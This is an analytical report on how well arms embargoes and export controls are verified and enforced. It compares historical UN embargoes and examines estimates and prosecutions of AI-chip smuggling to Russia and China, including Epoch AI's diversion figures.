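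The result for borders may also partly reflect reverse causation, since a target that has stopped fighting has less reason to smuggle. Changes of leadership also affected conduct, which improved in 7 of the 12 cases in which a leader died, resigned or lost power suddenly. If a rebel leader died during an embargo, observers could easily credit the embargo with the peace that followed.

Brzoska studied a larger sample of 74 cases between 1990 and 2005, including embargoes by single governments. About 30 percent had notable effects on the target's arms imports. Far fewer affected its policies, though longer embargoes were more likely to do so. Fruchart's team found that duration made little difference to the target's conduct, so it is uncertain whether keeping an embargo in place longer helps to change policy.

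Arms embargoes imposed by several governments did better than those imposed by a single government on all three measures: the target's arms imports, its policies, and the satisfaction of the governments imposing the embargo. Results were also better when participants worked harder to implement the embargo. These findings are good evidence that participation and effort are associated with success, but weaker evidence that monitoring causes it, because governments that care enough to check shipments are likely to also recruit allies and punish violators.

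### Signs of hidden trade

Smugglers hide their sales, so two pairs of researchers looked for traces in other data. In *Arms imports in the wake of embargoes*, Bove and Böhmelt (2021) examined countries that bordered a state in conflict between 1960 and 2018. They compared changes in arms imports between countries whose neighbour was under an embargo and countries whose neighbour was not. This difference-in-differences method helps separate the effect of the embargo from the effect of a war next door.

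When a country at war came under a binding UN or EU embargo, arms imports into neighbouring countries rose by more than 70 percent relative to a comparison group. A further analysis of individual exporters found that as their sales to the embargoed state fell, their sales to its neighbours rose. The embargo therefore reduced direct supply, but some of the lost trade seems to have shifted to neighbouring countries.

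The data do not show what happened to the weapons after that. The neighbours might have smuggled them across the border or kept them for fear that the war would spread. Bove and Böhmelt found that the neighbours were no more likely to fight a war with another state, which is some evidence against the second explanation, though a government may arm itself against a threat that never arrives. Their results are a good reason to inspect shipments to neighbouring countries, but only weak evidence that any particular shipment was illegal.

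*Detecting Illegal Arms Trade* (DellaVigna and La Ferrara, 2009) looked instead at the share prices of 153 arms makers. It assumed that some investors know which companies are selling illegally. If a war suddenly worsens during an embargo, a company secretly supplying arms should gain value because demand rises. A company that obeys the embargo should lose value because its legal sales will take longer to resume.

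They chose 18 sudden events during embargoes on eight countries, including Angola, Liberia and Yugoslavia. Eight made the conflict worse and ten eased it. They then calculated each company's abnormal return, the part of its share-price change that movements in the wider market did not explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual return when the market does not move, and β measures how strongly the share usually follows the market. Both are estimated from the previous year's prices. If α is 0, β is 1 and the market rises by 1 percent, a share that rises by 3 percent has an abnormal return of 2 percent. The table shows the average abnormal return over the three days around each event.

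| Company's home country | Conflict got worse | Conflict eased |
|---|---|---|
| Low corruption | −0.54% | +0.32% |
| High corruption | +1.06% | −0.49% |

Companies in countries with little corruption reacted as law-abiding sellers would, while those in more corrupt countries reacted as if they were profiting from illegal sales. The second pattern appeared in 13 of the 18 events, which would happen by chance about 5 percent of the time. The difference did not appear in conflicts without an embargo, which makes it less likely that companies in corrupt countries simply benefit more from any war.

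DellaVigna and La Ferrara estimate that illegal sales earned the typical company $1 million to $3 million a year. Small companies' shares reacted more strongly, probably because such sums matter more to them.

These results are averages across companies, so they do not show which companies broke an embargo, and they cannot distinguish direct sales to the target from resale by a customer. But the losses among companies in less corrupt countries are important evidence in favour of embargoes. If the embargoes had not restricted those companies' sales, their shares should not have fallen when peace became less likely.

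Jennifer Erickson's study of arms exports from 1981 to 2004, which Vorrath cites, found that embargoes reduced governments' arms exports. Multilateral embargoes did so even without outside enforcement, though the effect seemed to weaken towards the end of the period. Many suppliers will obey an unverified embargo because they support its purpose, want to protect their reputation or fear punishment at home. The supply that continues comes from those who care less about these things.

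### UN expert panels

In 1995, the Security Council created its first independent body to investigate embargo violations, for the embargo on Rwanda. Such bodies, now usually called panels of experts, became common after 1999. They collect evidence from governments, shipping records and visits to the region, then report to the committee that oversees the sanctions. They can only recommend action. By the end of 2006, 10 of the 27 embargoes had a panel. The embargo on Somalia was in force for ten years before it got one.

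Vorrath considers the panels a key reform because their reports give committees information and expose states that break the rules. Studies from the 2000s suggest that embargoes were becoming more effective by then, but the Security Council was also writing clearer rules and increasingly combining arms embargoes with travel bans, asset freezes and bans on exports such as diamonds. Any of these changes might have caused the improvement.

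A panel's report has little effect if the committee refuses to act. Committees decide by consensus, so any of the Security Council's fifteen members can block a decision. When Rwanda joined the Council in 2013, UN experts were accusing it of supporting the M23 rebels in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The committee for the Congo embargo almost stopped functioning while Rwanda was a member. The experts' work can also be dangerous. In 2017, two of the UN's experts on the country were killed there.

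The Security Council has seldom punished a government for violating an arms embargo on another party. It punished Liberia in 2001 for arming rebels in Sierra Leone, and Eritrea in 2009 for supporting armed groups in Somalia. Courts have convicted few arms brokers. In 2006 a Dutch court convicted the timber trader Guus van Kouwenhoven of supplying arms to Liberia. An appeal court acquitted him in 2008, and another sentenced him to 19 years in prison in 2017, long after Liberia's war had ended.

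More recent embargoes show another limit on verification. Many embargoes allow shipments to government forces, and those weapons can later be diverted in violation of the embargo. In the Central African Republic, most of the armed groups' equipment at one stage apparently came from state arsenals. In Sudan, the embargo covered only Darfur, so exporters could legally send weapons elsewhere in the country. The government was supposed to seek approval before moving them into Darfur, but in 2022 the UN panel reported that it had made no such requests and that violations continued unhindered. Border inspections would not have detected this kind of diversion, because the shipments were legal when they arrived.

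### Four embargoes compared

If a lack of verification causes embargoes to fail, embargoes with more verification should leak less. Verification varied widely among the embargoes on South Africa, Iraq, Yugoslavia and Libya.

#### South Africa

In August 1963, the UN Security Council called for a voluntary arms embargo against South Africa in response to apartheid. The United States stopped new arms sales and Britain soon restricted its own, but France became South Africa's main supplier of fighters, helicopters and submarines. South Africa also bought licences to make foreign weapons and used them to build an arms industry.

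The UN arms embargo on South Africa became binding in November 1977. France then refused to deliver two submarines and two small warships it was building for South Africa. The embargo had gaps, since it only asked states to review existing manufacturing licences with a view to ending them. Monitoring was also weak because the UN committee that oversaw the embargo had no inspectors and relied on governments and anti-apartheid campaigners for information.

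Arms continued to reach South Africa despite the embargo. Space Research Corporation, a North American artillery company, supplied tens of thousands of shells and the technology for long-range guns. Two of its executives pleaded guilty in the United States in 1980, but by then South Africa had what it needed to make the guns itself. Israel also remained an important supplier.

Under the arms embargo, South Africa had more trouble getting combat aircraft than simpler weapons. It could upgrade its old French Mirages but could not buy modern replacements. During the fighting in Angola in 1987–88, it faced newer Soviet-made fighters and could not easily replace any aircraft it lost. Few countries can make modern fighters or advanced AI chips, and a buyer cannot easily develop its own, so an embargo can restrict both even while smaller or simpler goods get through.

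The binding embargo on South Africa worked better than the voluntary one without much more verification. More suppliers took part, which reduced legal sales. But the change in law was not the only cause. France had begun restricting its sales in 1975, and the South African government's violent response to the Soweto uprising of 1976 made selling to it more embarrassing.

Information about violations mattered when someone was prepared to act on it. In 1986 the US Congress required the president to report which countries were violating the arms embargo on South Africa, and those countries could lose American military aid. The Israeli government had much more to lose from a cut in that aid than from another UN resolution. In March 1987, shortly before the report was due, Israel announced that it would sign no new military contracts with South Africa, though it continued to carry out existing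 ones.

#### Iraq

The Security Council banned almost all trade with Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and foreign navies began stopping ships that month. From 1991, UN inspectors searched Iraq for weapons of mass destruction and supervised their destruction. Under the Oil-for-Food Programme, which began operating in December 1996, buyers paid for Iraqi oil through an account controlled by the UN, and Iraq could spend the money only on approved goods.

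Of the four embargoes, the one on Iraq came closest to stopping supply. Iraq had been one of the world's largest arms importers in the 1980s, but under the embargo its imports fell to a small fraction of that level. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found that Iraq's conventional forces were badly run down, that it had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, and that it had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme.

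Iraq still got around the embargo. Investigators estimated that it had earned about $11 billion outside UN control, mostly by smuggling oil and trading with neighbouring countries. It used some of the money to buy missile engines and other military goods. Yugoslavia, which was itself under embargo for much of the period, supplied parts for aircraft and air defences. The United States and Britain knew about Iraq's oil sales to Jordan and Turkey but tolerated them because both countries were allies, so better monitoring could not have stopped those sales.

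UN inspectors left Iraq in December 1998 and did not return until November 2002. Iraq's illegal military imports grew while they were away, but so did its smuggling revenue, so the inspectors' absence may not have been the cause. Iraq did not rebuild its banned weapons programmes, but naval patrols and UN control of its oil money remained in place, so it is impossible to say how much inspections contributed on their own.

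The embargo on Iraq covered much of the civilian economy and caused severe hardship, which is one reason the UN later turned to narrower sanctions. A government that wanted to copy this approach for AI chips would have to decide whether to restrict the belligerent's income as well as its access to chips. The Iraqi case offers little evidence that inspections alone would produce a similar result.

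#### Yugoslavia

The embargo on Yugoslavia began in September 1991 and covered the whole country, then continued to apply to the states that emerged from it. Its monitoring was elaborate. Customs officers from other countries helped Yugoslavia's neighbours check goods, and warships patrolled the Adriatic Sea. NATO reported that its joint operation with the Western European Union challenged about 74,000 ships between 1993 and 1996 and boarded nearly 6,000 of them.

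According to Fruchart and colleagues, observers generally agree that this did little to stop the flow of arms. Several governments wanted weapons to get through. The United States tacitly approved Iranian deliveries to the Bosnian government, and in November 1994 it stopped using its ships to enforce the arms embargo against Bosnia, although their crews could still detect violations.

The embargo also applied to all sides, although some had much better access to weapons than others. Serb forces inherited much of the Yugoslav army's equipment and most of its arms industry, and reportedly supported the embargo. Croatia had a long coastline and could bring in weapons. The Bosnian government had few arms at the start and depended on routes through other countries.

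Suppose one side has 1,000 artillery pieces and the other has 100, and each could import 200 more. Without an embargo, they would have 1,200 and 300, and the ratio would fall from 10:1 to 4:1. A perfectly enforced embargo would stop all these imports, but it would also keep the ratio at 10:1, preserving the stronger side's advantage. An embargo on AI chips for both sides of a war would have a similar effect if one side already owned large data centres.

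Critics argued that the embargo prevented Bosnia from defending itself and prolonged the war. Britain and France, which had peacekeepers in Bosnia, replied that more weapons would spread the fighting and endanger their troops. Both arguments depend on the embargo having kept out a significant quantity of arms. It evidently restricted the Bosnian government's supply for some time, despite the violations.

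#### Libya

The Security Council imposed an arms embargo on Libya in February 2011, while Muammar Qadhafi's government was attacking its opponents. Some Council members soon helped arm those opponents. France told the UN that it had airdropped weapons so that civilians could defend themselves, and the United States seems to have encouraged Qatar and the United Arab Emirates to send arms. A separate resolution allowed states to use all necessary measures to protect civilians, and lawyers disagreed about whether it permitted the deliveries.

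After Qadhafi's fall, the Council relaxed the embargo to help the new government. Weapons meant for that government reached militias, and in August 2014 the Council required its committee to approve every delivery in advance. By then the country was splitting between rival governments, each with foreign supporters.

UN experts documented many violations of the arms embargo on Libya, often with flight records and photographs. From 2016 the Security Council also authorised searches of suspicious ships off the Libyan coast. Vorrath reports that between then and early 2020, EU forces searched six ships and seized weapons from two. But General Khalifa Haftar, whose forces attacked the capital in 2019, received most of his foreign support by land and air.

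In January 2020, governments involved in the war in Libya met in Berlin and promised to respect the UN arms embargo, as they were already legally required to do. There was clear evidence of new violations soon afterward. The EU began another naval mission that spring, but the mission still depended on other governments' cooperation. In November 2020, a German crew boarded a Turkish cargo ship and had to stop searching it when Turkey objected. The following March, the UN panel called the embargo "totally ineffective".

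A high chance of detection did not deter the governments behind the largest violations of the Libya embargo, because they had little reason to expect punishment. UN experts could name states and trace aircraft, but the Security Council was divided, and Russia, France and the United States had all given Haftar political support.

### Whether missing verification caused the leaks

These cases do not show a simple link between verification and success. South Africa's embargo became more effective with little verification, while Yugoslavia's and Libya's had much more and still leaked heavily. Iraq's had the most verification and the best results, but it also had naval interception and control of oil revenue. Such comparisons call for caution for three further reasons.

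The effect of arms embargoes is hard to measure because governments impose them in hard cases. A country already at war urgently needs weapons and often has allies willing to supply them, so it might import more arms than other countries even if the embargo reduced its imports. The effect of monitoring is hard to measure for a similar reason. The Security Council often created expert panels after an embargo had already been violated for years, as in Somalia. Embargoes with panels may look worse because the Council assigned panels where the problems were greatest.

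Monitoring also affects how many breaches anyone counts. Suppose smugglers make 100 illegal deliveries under an embargo with no monitoring panel, and journalists discover 3 of them. Under a second embargo, a panel deters some smugglers, so they make only 40 illegal deliveries, and the panel discovers 12. The monitored embargo appears to leak four times as much as the unmonitored one, although it actually leaks less than half as much. Share prices and neighbours' imports are useful evidence because they do not depend on investigators finding individual shipments.

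Differences in political will can make monitoring look more effective than it is. Powerful governments wanted to contain Iraq and paid for inspectors, warships and financial controls. They would probably have restricted its arms supply to some extent even without the inspectors. In Libya, powerful governments disagreed about who should win, which weakened enforcement and gave them reasons to supply arms. A comparison between the two countries therefore measures differences in commitment as well as verification.

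A better test would compare embargoes that differed only in monitoring, or compare one embargo before and after monitoring began, with everything else unchanged. Angola comes close to the second kind of test. The Security Council embargoed the rebel group UNITA in 1993, banned its diamond exports in 1998 and set up an expert panel in 1999. UNITA's income and fighting strength then fell significantly. But the panel was set up soon after the diamond ban, and the Angolan army was also attacking UNITA, so nobody can isolate the panel's effect.

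The evidence supports the narrower conclusions that unverified embargoes reduce sales by suppliers who are inclined to obey, while others keep selling, and that violations also continue under verification without enforcement, particularly when the violators are governments with powerful friends. These cases don't show that verification is useless, because the worst violations in Yugoslavia and Libya came from states that could survive exposure. Private brokers are more vulnerable to exposure. Taylor's supplier needed false papers to get four helicopters out of Europe, and lost three of them once the authorities in Slovakia and Moldova knew where they were going.

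## Controlled chips that reached Russia and China

The export controls on Russia are the closest existing case to an embargo on AI chips against a state at war. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, a coalition led by the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan has restricted exports of electronics and other goods that Russian arms makers need. China is not at war, but it has been the main target of controls on AI chips, and several researchers have estimated how many chips reached it anyway.

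### Russia's imports of war-critical goods

The coalition's list of high-priority goods has 50 entries, including integrated circuits, navigation equipment, bearings and machine tools. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, so researchers at the KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, add up the exports to Russia that other countries report. Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) found in *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* that Russia's imports of the listed goods fell to well under half of their pre-invasion average immediately after the controls began, and that direct exports from coalition countries almost disappeared.

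By late 2022, imports from China were offsetting part of the loss. China supplied 25 to 30 percent of the listed goods before the war, and its share later settled at around 75 percent or more. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), a later edition of the same study, reports that total imports have not returned to their pre-war level, although Russia's arms industry has expanded and needs more parts.

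China's exports of high-priority goods to Russia also fell, to $1.9 billion in the first half of 2025, about 7 percent less than a year earlier, according to SCEEUS's *Despite falling oil and car shipments dragging down headline trade figures*. Using Russian customs records, The Insider found that Chinese deliveries of manufacturing equipment had fallen too, while new supply routes had appeared through countries such as Gabon and Haiti. It attributes the decline mainly to Russia's shrinking funds and closer oversight of trade, but acknowledges that Russia may also be making more of the equipment itself or importing it without declaring it.

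The real fall in imports was probably smaller than the KSE figures suggest. The United Arab Emirates, which supplied about 5 percent of the listed goods in 2023, publishes no detailed data. Countries that do report have a reason to hide sales that might bring sanctions on them, and early comparisons with Russian customs records suggest that China and Hong Kong underreport. These gaps make the exact drop hard to measure, but they are unlikely to account for a drop of more than half.

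Integrated circuits are the listed goods most similar to AI chips, and Russia has struggled to replace them. Before the war it bought most of its highest-priority circuits from the Netherlands, at about $20 million a month in 2021. It seems to have stockpiled them before invading, since these imports jumped to $63 million that December. Hong Kong later became the largest supplier, but its sales hardly make up for the lost Dutch supply. Some of the circuits from Hong Kong are probably Western products that dealers re-exported at a markup.

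Russia had less trouble getting bearings and optical parts, which many more countries can supply. It bought more of them from Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand, and its total imports probably fell little.

#### Pressure on transit countries

*A game of cat and mouse*, by the Polish research institute OSW, finds that governments outside the coalition typically acted against the trade only under pressure from the countries behind the sanctions.

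Such pressure can work quickly, as it did in India. In 2023 India sold Russia between $1 million and $10 million a month of a group of goods that includes electronic components, navigation equipment and digital cameras. Sales reached $69 million in June 2024. In July the US Treasury reportedly warned Indian banks about handling payments for sensitive goods, under an order that let it sanction foreign banks for helping Russia's arms industry. Sales rose to $137 million in August, then fell back to $7 million in September.

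The United States only had to persuade banks that Russian business was not worth the risk of losing access to the US financial system. It did not need to prove that any particular shipment had reached an arms factory, because the trade data already showed the surge. China's role matters most, and China is harder to pressure. The Cipher Brief's *Russia's War Economy Lifeline* reports that Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and China together accounted for about 86 percent of shipments of battlefield goods to Russia over a recent year.

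### What Russia pays

The KSE researchers measure the extra price Russia pays as a premium:

premium = (price Russia pays ÷ price other buyers pay) − 1

In 2025 Russia paid China about four times what China's other customers paid, a premium of about 300 percent. But the premium over world prices on all its high-priority imports was below 50 percent for most of the war, and it seems to have fallen recently.

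The two figures use different benchmarks. If China charges most customers $40 for a component and Russia $160, and the world average price is $115, Russia pays a 300 percent premium over China's usual price but only 39 percent over the world average. The overall figure is also lower because Russia gets some goods from other countries at little or no premium.

The 300 percent figure is weak evidence of how much the controls raised costs. Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021, possibly because it bought better or more expensive versions of the same type of product. Risinger and Hilgenstock do not claim that the controls caused the increase, and their results depend on how they treat extreme prices. But the premium roughly doubled in 2023, when China began supplying much more, and kept rising as Russia became more dependent on China.

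Machine tools are the clearest example of how a state at war can pay to get around an embargo. Russia used to buy nearly all its computer-controlled machine tools from coalition countries, and now has almost no alternative to Chinese ones. The premium it pays China for them settled near 300 percent in 2025, yet machine tools are the only one of the six listed categories in which Russia's imports have grown since the controls began.

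### Western chips in Russian weapons

Ukraine's anti-corruption agency found 2,797 foreign components in Russian weapons, 72 percent of them from the United States (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Most such parts are cheap microcontrollers and similar chips also found in cars and household devices. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress acknowledged that one country's controls on widely available goods are generally less effective.

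A count of components does not show when Russia bought them, so some may have come from prewar stocks. Nvidia's Jetson Orin modules are better evidence of recent supply. These are small computers that run AI software inside robots, cameras and other devices. In June 2025 Ukrainian forces shot down a new version of the Shahed-136 attack drone that carried a Jetson Orin and an infrared camera. Khrystoforov (2025) reported in *Ukraine's Defence Intelligence reveals contents of new Shahed drone with AI* that Ukrainian intelligence had already found the module in another Russian drone, the V2U, which can search for and strike targets on its own.

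In August 2026 Ukrainian intelligence said it had also found a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M. OODA Loop's *Ukraine says Nvidia Jetson gear found in Russian S-71M missile* points out that this Jetson model went on sale a year after Nvidia closed its Russian offices and stopped direct sales in 2022. Russia must therefore have got it through an intermediary.

Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that the modules are consumer-grade products for students, developers and startups, and that it would cut off any distributor that broke US export controls (*Russia allegedly field testing deadly next gen AI drone powered by Nvidia*). After the missile discovery, it added that used modules are available from many resellers. A distributor may not know where a module ends up after several resales, so much of this trade would continue despite the threat to cut off supply.

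The discoveries also suggest that Russia still depends on foreign technology. Ukrainian intelligence believes that Russia cannot yet fully replace high-tech foreign components with its own, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (2026). The assessment comes from Russia's enemy, but the use of a US module in a newly designed missile supports it.

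### Whether AI chips have reached Russia

A Jetson module runs a small model inside a weapon and is far less powerful than a data-centre chip such as the H100. There is little public evidence that Russia obtained data-centre chips in 2025 and 2026. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes five US prosecutions, all concerning shipments to China. Gerut's examples of smuggling to Russia involve ordinary chips. Trade figures are of limited use because customs codes such as "processors and controllers" do not separate AI chips from far cheaper ones.

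More AI chips may have reached Russia than the few known cases suggest. Ukrainian investigators find Jetson modules because the weapons that carry them land in Ukraine, but they could not inspect a rack of H100s in Moscow. US investigators may also be paying less attention to Russia. David Rybicki, an export-control lawyer whom Gerut interviewed, said that their top priority is anything connected to China. He also said that controlled technology passes through the same kinds of third countries, such as Turkey and the United Arab Emirates, on its way to Russia or China. A dealer who can deliver AI servers to China might therefore be able to deliver them to Russia.

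Smuggling enough AI chips for a large data centre would still be harder than supplying drone makers. Buyers could get the modules for a thousand drones, one per drone, in small numbers from many resellers. A thousand H100s fill 125 servers with eight chips each. One US case concerns a purchase of 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million. At that price, 125 would cost roughly $35 million. An order that large is more likely to attract a supplier's attention, though much larger orders for China have gone through.

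### Epoch AI's estimate for China

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated how much computing power smugglers had physically moved into China by the end of 2025. The estimate excludes chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, a practice that was generally legal at the time. Epoch separately estimated how many chips left legal supply chains for China and how many were for sale on the black market there. Every smuggled chip should pass through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree.

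#### Chips diverted from legal buyers

The researchers collected diversion cases from indictments and news investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The cases involved about 157,000 chips, with computing power equal to 282,000 H100s. Almost nine-tenths of that computing power comes from the case over servers made by the US company Super Micro, at about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and from the Singapore-based cloud provider Megaspeed, at 111,000.

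The researchers then discounted these figures because some accusations may be false and some diverted chips may not have reached China. For Super Micro, they assumed smugglers had diverted between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers in the indictment. For Megaspeed, they allowed for anything from none to all of the 50,000 suspect chips. They also assumed reports were about 80 percent accurate overall.

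Finally, they adjusted for undiscovered cases. Their central assumption was that journalists and authorities had found 25 percent of the diverted computing power, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent. They had no measured detection rate for chips, so they based this partly on the rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent).

A simplified version of the calculation uses the middle of each range. It counts three-quarters of the Super Micro total, half of the Megaspeed total and all of the 30,000 H100-equivalents from other cases:

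(0.75 × 141,000 + 0.5 × 111,000 + 30,000) × 0.8 ≈ 153,000

If these are 25 percent of all diverted chips, the total is 153,000 ÷ 0.25, or about 610,000 H100-equivalents. The result depends heavily on the detection rate:

| Assumed detection rate | Total diverted to China (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges instead of using only their midpoints. The median result was about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

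The Megaspeed figure is especially uncertain. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. At a US Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Nvidia was still investigating and had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips to China. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after inspections were blocked, and that the Justice Department is also investigating. If Megaspeed diverted nothing, the total in the simplified calculation drops from 610,000 to about 430,000.

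#### Chips on sale in China

Epoch AI estimated resales by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handled. Newspaper investigations in 2024 had found 70 to 100 distributors and online shops, so Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers for that year and a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025, when there was less reporting. It assumed that most sellers handled between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. For April to July 2025 it allowed for larger volumes, because demand for smuggled chips rose after the United States also restricted Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for legal sale to China.

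The estimate also included chips that companies smuggle themselves, without a dealer. Its central assumption was that 82 percent of smuggled computing power passes through dealers. For example, if 75 dealers sell 2,000 chips each, they sell 150,000, and the total including companies' own smuggling is 150,000 ÷ 0.82, or about 183,000.

This method produced a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The upper end is very high because the calculation multiplies the number of sellers by the sales per seller, and both are uncertain.

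#### The combined figure

Epoch AI combined the two results, giving more weight to the diversion estimate because it relies more on documented cases. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's AI computing power and about 3 percent of the world's. It is also three times the computing power of all the H20 chips China imported legally before the April 2025 restriction.

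The combined interval is narrower than either of the original ones, and perhaps too narrow, because the two sides share five of the documented cases. Errors in the reports of those cases would shift both results in the same direction. The agreement between the two sides gives the estimate some support, but less than it would if their evidence were separate.

### Two earlier estimates

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk, used the CNAS figure as the starting point for an estimate covering 2025. The table shows median estimates of computing power as Epoch AI reports them.

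| Period | Earlier estimate (H100-equivalents) | Epoch AI (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | 312,000 (ChinaTalk) | 480,000 |
| Total through 2025 | 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 663,000 |

Much of the difference between Epoch AI's and ChinaTalk's estimates comes from assumptions about which chips smugglers carried. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates that 280,000 chips were smuggled, 30 percent more than ChinaTalk's 216,000, but its estimate of their computing power is 54 percent higher. Epoch AI assumed that about half of the chips smuggled that year were Blackwells. The Super Micro indictment and reporting from the Chinese black market both suggest that many were.

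The three estimates are not independent of one another. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled the resale part of its estimate on the CNAS method. CNAS made one separate check by searching three Chinese online marketplaces in late 2024. It found 132 listings for controlled chips, and the stated stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls these figures patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers may exaggerate their stock or advertise the same chips twice.

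CNAS also estimated how much smuggling had added to the computing power that China acquired in 2024. The median estimate was 10 percent for training models, with a range of 1 to 40 percent, and 6 percent for running them, with a range of 1 to 30 percent. The effect on AI development may have been larger than these medians suggest. By 2025 Chinese developers had produced 22 notable models with known training hardware, and they had trained only two of them on Chinese chips.

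### The US prosecutions

#### Super Micro

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in Taiwan; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. AP reports that, according to the indictment, Liaw and Chang directed a company in Southeast Asia to order $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the group diverted at least $510 million worth to China.

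The $510 million covers only shipments between late April and mid-May 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. The indictment alleges that most of the servers the company ordered went to China, so the total could be much higher. Prosecutors also allege that the group deceived inspectors from Super Micro and the Commerce Department.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to break export controls and obstruction of justice. He has agreed to give prosecutors information and testimony on request, and a judge is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang is still at large. Super Micro is not a defendant, and it said in August that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty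 to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

Sun's guilty plea makes it much harder to dismiss the case as a paperwork misunderstanding, but it does not prove the charges against Liaw and Chang. The plea came well over a year after the spring 2025 shipments. BIS had put a hold on shipments to the Southeast Asian company before the indictment became public, so the authorities may have stopped later deliveries.

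#### Other cases

Other prosecutions involve smaller quantities, but some show shipments that the authorities or suppliers stopped:

- **Hao Global.** The owner of this Texas company pleaded guilty to smuggling H100 and H200 chips in a case involving at least $160 million worth of goods. Prosecutors called it the first conviction for diverting AI technology. The US attorney said that the authorities had also kept about $100 million more from going overseas, as KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports.
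- **Janford Realtor.** Prosecutors say that a Florida property company with no completed property deals bought chips for China. The scheme allegedly got 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China, but law enforcement disrupted two further attempts, involving H100 and H200 chips.
- **Earthmade Computer.** On 1 October 2026 the authorities arrested the owner of this California company over servers worth more than $300 million, according to U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* explains that the servers allegedly went first to Malaysia and Singapore, for which exporters did not need a licence at the time.
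- **Taiwan.** In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. They allege that 74 of the servers, or 57 percent, entered China.

In another case, US authorities allege that three people used false end-user documents to order 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023. The order failed because of a supplier's compliance checks, and a later order for 500 servers also failed. Checks before a sale can therefore prevent some diversion even if nobody inspects the chips afterwards. Epoch AI's total excludes these orders because it covers only chips that arrived.

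Prosecutions also depend on export policy, which can change. On 8 December 2025, the day the Justice Department announced the Hao Global case, President Trump said the United States would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers, as Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) notes. Trump's announcement did not make the earlier shipments legal, but it left less reason to smuggle H200s.

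#### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia's Jensen Huang told the Senate that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, but maintained that the company had followed the export rules, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). He blamed a complicated supply chain in which the chips pass through several customers before being diverted.

The company also argues that smuggled systems are a poor purchase because it does not support them. It told Gerut that diversion was a "recipe for failure" as systems become larger and more complex. This argument is more convincing for a large cluster, where many chips must work together, than for a single server that a local technician can repair. Chinese buyers have still paid far more than the usual price for unsupported servers, so many of them evidently expect the hardware to be useful. The lack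 of support probably makes smuggled chips less valuable but still worth buying.

### Whether the risk of detection deters smugglers

Diversion pays when the extra profit exceeds the chance of detection times the penalty. Epoch AI puts resale prices in China at about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The table applies the maximum US civil penalty, twice the transaction's value, to these markups and to two reported deals. It treats the whole markup as profit.

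| Original price | Resale price | Break-even chance, maximum penalty | Break-even chance, half the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $180 million | $230 million | 11% | 22% |
| $100 million | $150 million | 17% | 33% |
| $100 million | $200 million | 25% | 50% |
| $50 million | $103 million | 26% | 51% |

A 25 percent chance of paying the maximum penalty would remove nearly all of a smuggler's profit, even when prices double. At the same chance but half the maximum penalty, diversion would be profitable in every row except the top one. With the maximum penalty, diversion would be profitable in every row if the chance were 10 percent and in none if it were 80 percent. Epoch AI's range for the detection rate is therefore too wide to determine whether current penalties are high enough.

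The chance of punishment is probably below the detection rate, because Epoch AI counts a diversion as detected if a journalist reports it, even if nobody pays a fine, and selling controlled chips is not illegal inside China. But the table leaves out smugglers' costs and the threat of prison, which both make diversion less attractive.

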